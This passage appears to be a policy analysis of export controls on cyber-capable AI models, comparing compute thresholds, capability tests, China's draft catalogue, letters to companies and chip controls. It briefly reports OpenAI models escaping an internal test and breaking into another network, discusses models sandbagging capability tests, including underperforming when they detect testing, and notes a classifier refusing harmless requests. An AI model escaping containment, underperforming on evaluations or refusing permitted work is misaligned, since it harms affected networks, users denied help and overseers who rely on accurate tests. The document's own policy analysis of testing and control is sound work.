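Five Democratic senators criticised this approach in a letter of 3 August, warning that customers and allies may turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict whether American ones will stay available (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company on the Entity List roughly doubled after the suspension. That rise reflects investors' expectations more than customers' behaviour, and Anthropic's models were available again within three weeks. But a hospital or power company would still have reason to consider the suspension when choosing a supplier.

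The complaint about unequal treatment is partly that, if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a consistent policy would have treated it the same way. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. The complaint is also about motive, because the administration was in a public fight with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic.

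This does not prove that Commerce acted out of spite. Officials had received a report about Fable 5 from a credible company, and the underlying model appears to have been better at hacking than GPT-5.5. But because the government gave no reasons, it cannot easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

Hoefer points out that the letter left open whether a government should restrict a model only when it adds to what attackers can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. The second would cover many more models, since most advanced ones have some ability that officials could call dangerous, but it is easier to administer because it doesn't require tracking what every rival model can do.

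The restrictions immediately hindered security teams. Partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access for two weeks, and foreign partners lost it for longer. Attackers, meanwhile, could still use open models and older closed ones. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that more than 100 researchers eventually objected that the ban was interfering with defensive work.

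The settlement may also have had a lasting downside, because the new classifier rejected more harmless requests. The senators' letter cites a case from July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. The victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The June letter did not cause those refusals, but a developer that fears losing its whole product over a narrow bypass has good reason to make its models refuse more.

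Many ordinary customers build a model into their own software, where employees in several countries may use it without knowing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to find everywhere their software connected to the models and check which foreign employees could reach them that way. If Anthropic had kept the models running for Americans only, each of these customers would have needed a way to sort its staff by nationality.

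### Later models

The closest parallel was OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release. The senators described the limited release as the result of discussions with the administration and mentioned no licence requirement. OpenAI's customers also had to wait for a new model, but the company could plan the launch around the limits instead of withdrawing a product already in use.

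No similar letter to another model developer has become public, but BIS keeps such letters confidential, so it may have sent others. The public learned of this one when Anthropic switched off a product that millions of people were using. A letter about an unreleased model could remain secret for much longer.

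## What a replacement control would have to do

When BIS removed ECCN 4E091, it left no standing control aimed at the weights of cyber-capable models. An official drafting a new one could revive the compute threshold, test models for hacking skill, borrow from a list that China proposed in October 2026, rely on letters to individual companies, or leave weights alone and control chips. The official should ask four questions about each design:

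- Does it catch the dangerous model without catching a crowd of harmless ones?
- Can an exporter tell in advance whether it needs a licence?
- How easily can someone evade it?
- What does it cost defenders and allied countries?

The answers depend on the model, so this section uses three examples. The first is a large, closed, general-purpose model, trained in the United States with 3 × 10^26 operations, that can carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. The second is a small closed model with 8 billion parameters, trained with about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, that a US security company has fine-tuned to write exploits. The third is GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model.

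### Reviving the compute threshold

The large model is well over the old threshold of 10^26 operations, so a revived 4E091 would cover it. The small model is far below:

10^26 ÷ (4.8 × 10^23) ≈ 208

A threshold about 200 times lower would cover it, but BIS would then have to license many chatbots and translation models not built for hacking.

A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts. BIS would have to specify how to count some operations, especially in reinforcement learning, but it could do so in a few lines. Evasion is a harder problem. Few companies would limit the training of a leading model just to stay under 10^26 operations, but a buyer can make a smaller model much better at hacking by letting it process more tokens.

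A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. BIS tried to prevent this in 4E091 by tying the control to the best published model, but efficient Chinese training would probably have defeated that. A simpler rule would compare hacking skill directly and drop a closed model from the control once a published model did as well on the same attacks. If the gap between open and closed models stayed at its recent size, most weights would remain under control for roughly four to seven months. The benefit is modest, but software companies would have time to fix the flaws that the new model can find.

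The burden on allies comes from the licensing terms rather than the threshold. BIS could keep the threshold at 10^26 operations and still let a company in Warsaw receive weights on the same terms as one in Dublin.

### Testing for cyber skill

Under a capability trigger, BIS would control a model's weights once the model reached a set score on tests of cyber capability. This could cover a small model that writes exploits and exempt a large one that is useless to hackers. The hard part is measuring the capability reliably enough to base a legal duty on the result.

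#### Who tests, and on what

Developers know their models best but would profit from a low score. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no such interest, but it could not test every model a US company might send abroad. Developers would probably have to run the tests themselves, while CAISI checked a sample and all the borderline cases.

The test tasks should resemble what an attacker has to do. A test based on finding bugs would cover too many models, since even small ones can often find them. Building a working exploit and getting through a whole network are better measures.

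China already has a graded test of this general kind. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that CAICT, a government research institute, assesses vulnerability-finding agents against 12 requirements covering the variety of their targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of their findings. A system from the security company 360 was the first to pass. But a company facing an export test would want to fail, whereas 360 wanted to pass because the result helps it sell the product.

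#### How precise the scores are

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) gives results from ExploitBench, a test in which Anthropic gave two models 410 attempts each at exploiting software from start to finish. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times, or 13.7 percent, and GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times, or 12.2 percent. If BIS had drawn the line at 13 percent, Mythos Preview would have needed a licence and GLM-5.3 would not. Even if every attempt were independent of the others, the standard error of such a score would be

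√(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two models. BIS could handle this with a band around the line, within which CAISI would run many more attempts before deciding.

Testers also disagree. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models on cyber skill, while Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, also GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. A regulation would have to name the tests, because each laboratory would otherwise interpret "advanced cyber capability" differently.

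#### When scores drift

A model that passes a test can later score higher if someone writes better software to run it or gives it more tokens. If BIS set its threshold at a time horizon of 10 hours but tested with a small token budget, AISI's results suggest that it would clear models that any buyer could get past 10 hours for a few dollars.

The test budget should match what a determined attacker could spend. BIS could also make each clearance expire, perhaps after six months, so that the developer must retest the model with current tools before sending out more copies. BIS could not recall copies already abroad, which is a reason to set the capability threshold somewhat below the level that officials fear.

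Tests also become outdated once the leading models succeed at nearly every task in them. BIS would need a way to replace tasks without a new rulemaking each time. For example, the regulation could specify the type of task and let CAISI publish the current set.

#### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might submit a version trained to refuse security tasks, or run the test with poor tools. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, without anyone at the company intending it.

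A test of weights should disregard refusals, because whoever receives the weights can train the refusals away. Testers would need the version without safeguards and permission to train it briefly on cyber tasks before scoring it, since such training often brings out abilities that a model has but does not show. They could also compare the result with the model's programming scores and investigate further if a model that programs very well can't write a simple exploit. The EAR already prohibit false statements to BIS, which should discourage the cruder attempts to hide a model's abilities.

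These measures cannot prove that a model lacks a skill, but they would make cheating risky for a large company, where many employees might report it. The small exploit-writing model is a bigger gap, since nobody would think to test it unless the rule required it. BIS could require a test whenever a developer has trained a model on exploits or other offensive material, regardless of how much compute the training used.

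### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48. It opened a draft revision of the country's export catalogue for comment and imposed a registration requirement effective the same day.

#### The duty already in force

According to the announcement's text from 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, a company must register on a government website before it exports any of the 40 technologies in the draft, 23 of which concern AI. This applies even to exports that the company had started but not finished. A company has to register if it

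- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses the technology for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control while it holds the technology;
- receives notice from the ministry that some other case requires it.

The company reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registration is not a licence. The ministry learns what is leaving the country, but the export can go ahead without its approval. On 23 October, the AI developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

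#### What the draft would restrict

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and its restrictions would apply only once the ministries issued a final catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2025 edition that the catalogue has two parts. One lists technologies that nobody may export, and the other lists technologies whose export is restricted, which in practice means that exporters need a licence.

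Token Runner went through the annex item by item. A large model would fall on the restricted list if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The second condition matters for Chinese developers, who are short of chips. Kimi K3, for example, has well over 2 trillion parameters but was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A parameter count is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

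The ranking condition would catch an efficient model that is under both numerical thresholds. But an exporter couldn't be sure in advance whether a model meets that condition, because it might be ninth on one leaderboard and twelfth on another, and newer models could push it down between signing a contract and delivery. A model over either threshold would stay controlled even if it fell in the rankings, since any one condition is enough. The draft would therefore have much the same problem with ageing models as 4E091.

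The draft deals with hacking separately. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 谢 and 黄 (2026) write that China would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. As the ministry's spokesperson described them, neither item depends on model size, so the small exploit-writing model would probably fall under one of them.

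This is the draft's best idea, but its terms are its main weakness. A ban makes no allowance for a security company that attacks only its customers' networks, with their permission, whereas the US cybersecurity entries have License Exception ACE for such cases. Restricting vulnerability discovery could also slow defenders, because they use the same tools as attackers. Like the US entries, the draft would leave unclear whether a general model counts as hacking technology because it happens to be good at hacking.

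Advanced agents, which 4E091 did not cover, would also need a licence. According to Token Runner, the annex defines them by their ability to break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. But these thresholds measure scale, and a penetration-testing agent with five well-chosen tools would fall below the 200-tool threshold.

#### What the draft would leave open

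The spokesperson said that the controls on large models would not cover use through an API, an app, a website or an online software service. If a bank in Singapore wanted to run a restricted model on its own servers, the Chinese developer would need a licence, but the bank could use the same model online without one. A developer putting the model on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. The United States made almost the same distinction in 2025, then went beyond it in the June 2026 letter. An advantage of China's version is that customers know in advance that their online access is safe.

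The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release, so it does not cover GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in August. A new release would need a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically and almost immediately. This would give Beijing a record of each major release, and perhaps a way to stop one, without holding back its own developers.

### Letters to individual companies

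The Commerce Department can send a letter about any model it knows of, including a small one, and the letter takes effect at once. The main limit is that Commerce may not know about a model. Officials heard about Fable 5 because Amazon's researchers had tested it, but a small company that quietly sells an exploit-writing model to a few clients may never attract that kind of attention.

An exporter cannot tell in advance whether it will receive a letter. Mayer Brown notes that the June action also left cloud-computing companies uncertain, because the government had treated providing access to a model as something it could license. Customers can easily evade the control by switching to another company's similarly capable model. This approach also had the worst side effects of any design, since Anthropic's partners lost a tool they were using to defend their own systems.

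Letters are still worth keeping for emergencies, but BIS could make them less damaging by publishing rules for their use. It could state what kind of finding justifies a letter, exempt vetted defenders from the start, and let each letter lapse after 30 days unless BIS publishes its reasons with sensitive details removed. Commerce would lose some flexibility, but it lifted most of the June restrictions within 18 days, so a 30-day limit would not have hindered it.

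### Controlling chips and remote computing instead

BIS chose this design in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. A cluster at the rule's threshold, about 750 H100 chips, would need more than 30 years to train an equivalent of the large model. For the small model, at the same 3 × 10^17 operations a second, the sum is

(4.8 × 10^23) ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 1.6 million seconds, or about 19 days

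Chip controls therefore work well against the large model's competitors but hardly at all against small hacking models. Adding only the exploit training to a published model would take far less time than training a small model from scratch. Chip controls also don't stop a US developer from sending finished weights abroad.

This design depends on China wanting the chips. According to AI Central, a newsletter, the United States cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in January 2026 on condition that the chips stayed there. That same month, Chinese customs agents were instructed to block them, and Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. Some local governments already required state-owned data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese makers. The more China replaces American chips, the less BIS can achieve by withholding them.

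Defenders and allies lose little, because they can still use any model they like. The burden falls on data centres, which must find out who owns their customers, and on the customers. China Trade News (2026) warned Chinese companies abroad that US controls were shifting from goods that cross borders to remote access, and that the companies might have their services interrupted and be unable to fulfil contracts.

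### What to do about open weights

None of these designs could control GLM-5.3 as a US rule, because a Chinese company trained it and anyone can download it. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls can help only where something still has to pass through a chokepoint. Possible chokepoints suggested by the five designs include the chips a developer needs to train the next model, the closed models whose answers it may use as training data, and the moment before an American company publishes its own weights.

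The last of these is the most disputed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter from July, signed by more than 250 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that released weights are beyond their developer's control, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They nevertheless oppose prohibition, on several grounds:

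- Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.
- Outside researchers can examine open models and find their flaws, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
- Premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". On distillation, they ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies against unlawful copying of closed models, rather than sweeping limits on a technique that many developers use legitimately.

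Khawam and the signatories disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither thinks a government can recall published weights. The signatories also make a strong point about overseas competition. The best open models are already Chinese, so if BIS stopped a US company from publishing a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, American developers would lose customers while attackers could simply use GLM-5.3.

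But waiting for demonstrated harm makes little sense when publishing a model's weights can't be undone. The argument that defenders need comparable models supports giving them access, which a developer can do before it publishes the weights. A few weeks' head start can help defenders a lot, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest. According to EconoTimes, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 two weeks before it made the weights available, which suggests that a short delay need not ruin a launch.

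As a middle course, BIS could require a test and a release delay of perhaps 60 days, with early access for defenders, but only for an open model that clearly beats every published one at hacking. This would probably affect no American developer at present, because the best American open model is well behind the best Chinese one in general ability, but it would matter if an American model caught up.

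Only Beijing has any direct control over the next GLM. Its spokesperson justified the draft partly by the danger of malicious-code technology reaching "non-state actors", and called for dialogue with other countries about the spread of AI technology. American officials have the same worry, so the two countries could conceivably agree to test the strongest open models before release. But automatic licences suggest that Beijing isn't yet interested in slowing its own developers.

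### What Congress has proposed

The ENFORCE Act came closest to giving BIS a power specifically for AI models. Representative Michael McCaul and several colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2024, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month. It would have let BIS control the export of AI systems that pose a serious risk to national security, and require Americans to get licences to work on them with foreigners. The bill's interim definition of these systems was based on what they could do, and one of its examples was finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

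The bills that have made progress since then are mostly about hardware and access to it. The Remote Access Security Act, perhaps the closest to a successor, passed the House in January 2026 and was still pending in June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act, which deals with chip-making equipment, in April, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). Neither bill would set a test for dangerous models. The same bulletin reports that BIS had submitted a 2027 budget request meant to strengthen its export controls and enforcement.

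Whether BIS needs new authority depends on what it wants to control. It needs none to license the export of closed weights. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers technology, and BIS created 4E091 under it. Nothing in the Act requires a list entry to be based on compute, so BIS could already write one based on cyber tests.

A replacement control could also give developers a reason to test their models without requiring them to. If weights above a compute threshold needed a licence unless the developer had passed the test, most developers would choose to take it. Requiring a test for a model that a company never intends to export would probably need a new law.

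Congress could help most with online access, because the June letter did not settle whether such access counts as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority, but BIS would still have to decide which models to control.

Controlling published weights raises a constitutional problem that a statute can't remove. BIS's own regulations exclude published technology from export controls, and BIS has narrowed that exclusion before, for computer files that let a machine make a gun. BIS might have the authority to make a similar exception for the most dangerous weights, but developers would almost certainly challenge it under the First Amendment. A short delay in publishing a few models' weights would be easier to defend than a ban.

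### Comparing the designs

An official can combine these options. Compute is a good criterion for choosing which large models to test, and training on exploits is a good one for small models. The test results could then determine who needs a licence, with exceptions modelled on License Exception ACE for allies and defenders. Letters would remain available for emergencies, and chip controls would slow foreign competitors.

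Under such a rule, the developer of the large model would need a licence to sell the weights to a trading company in Shanghai, but could send them to a vetted incident response team in Warsaw without one. A customer-service model trained with as much compute would pass the test and could be exported anywhere the general controls allow. The security company would have to test its exploit-writing model, but could probably still sell it to clients in most countries. The rule would not remove GLM-5.3 from the internet.

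The table takes each design on its own, as a US rule.

| Design | Covers the large closed model? | Covers the small exploit-writing model? | Covers GLM-5.3? | Can the exporter tell in advance? | Easiest evasion | Cost to defenders and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes | No | No | Yes, before training starts | Give a smaller model more tokens | High on 4E091's terms, lower with better exceptions |
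| Cyber-capability trigger | Yes | Yes, if someone tests it | No, though testers can measure it | Only after testing | Underperform on the test | Low, if the exceptions favour defenders |
| A copy of China's draft | Yes | Probably, under the cyber items | No. In China, new open releases would get automatic licences | Yes for compute and parameters, not for rank | Stay just under the numbers | High for penetration testers, low for online users |
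| Letters to companies | Yes, once Commerce acts | Only if Commerce hears of it | No | No | Switch to another developer's model | Very high in June 2026 |
| Chips and remote computing | No, but rivals find it harder to train an equivalent | No | No, but successors may take longer | Usually, if it knows who the data centre's customers are | Run a finished model on a few chips | Low |
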